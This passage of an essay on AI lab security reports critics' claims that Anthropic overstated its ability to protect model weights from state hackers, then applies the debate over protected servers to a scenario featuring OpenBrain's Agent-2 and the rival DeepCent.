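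Critics had already accused Anthropic of adjusting its promises to what it could deliver. In May 2025, Greenblatt objected in *ryan_greenblatt's Shortform* that the company had exempted some insiders from its security standard about a week before announcing that it was applying the standard. After the 2026 change, another critic, with an amateur background in computer security, said Anthropic employees had for years dismissed warnings that they could not keep out state hackers. The critic thought this had misled people outside the company too, including some who had supported racing China to build powerful AI because they assumed China could not steal it.

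Anthropic replies that the old policy led to stronger safeguards, and that the company put its ASL-3 protections in place at a reasonable cost. It still plans research projects aimed at "unprecedented levels of information security". Both sides can be right, because the policy may well have improved security against criminals while giving a false impression of security against states. Their dispute is mostly about what Anthropic promised, and the company no longer claims that it alone could protect its weights from a leading state.

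One commenter on the new policy pointed out that the US government already uses Claude to process classified information, which suggests that a laboratory can keep at least some copies of its weights on well-protected servers. The critic answered that Anthropic also stores the same weights in many ordinary datacenters with internet connections, which a thief could target instead, and that closing those would mean giving up nearly all its revenue. The commenter then suggested keeping only the models used for AI research on protected servers. The critic replied that building the infrastructure would stop a company's frontier training for months, if not years.

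OpenBrain is in the position the commenter had in mind, and it could protect Agent-2 without losing any customers. But its leaders would have to accept the delay before the theft, when DeepCent is only six months behind and the danger still seems hypothetical.
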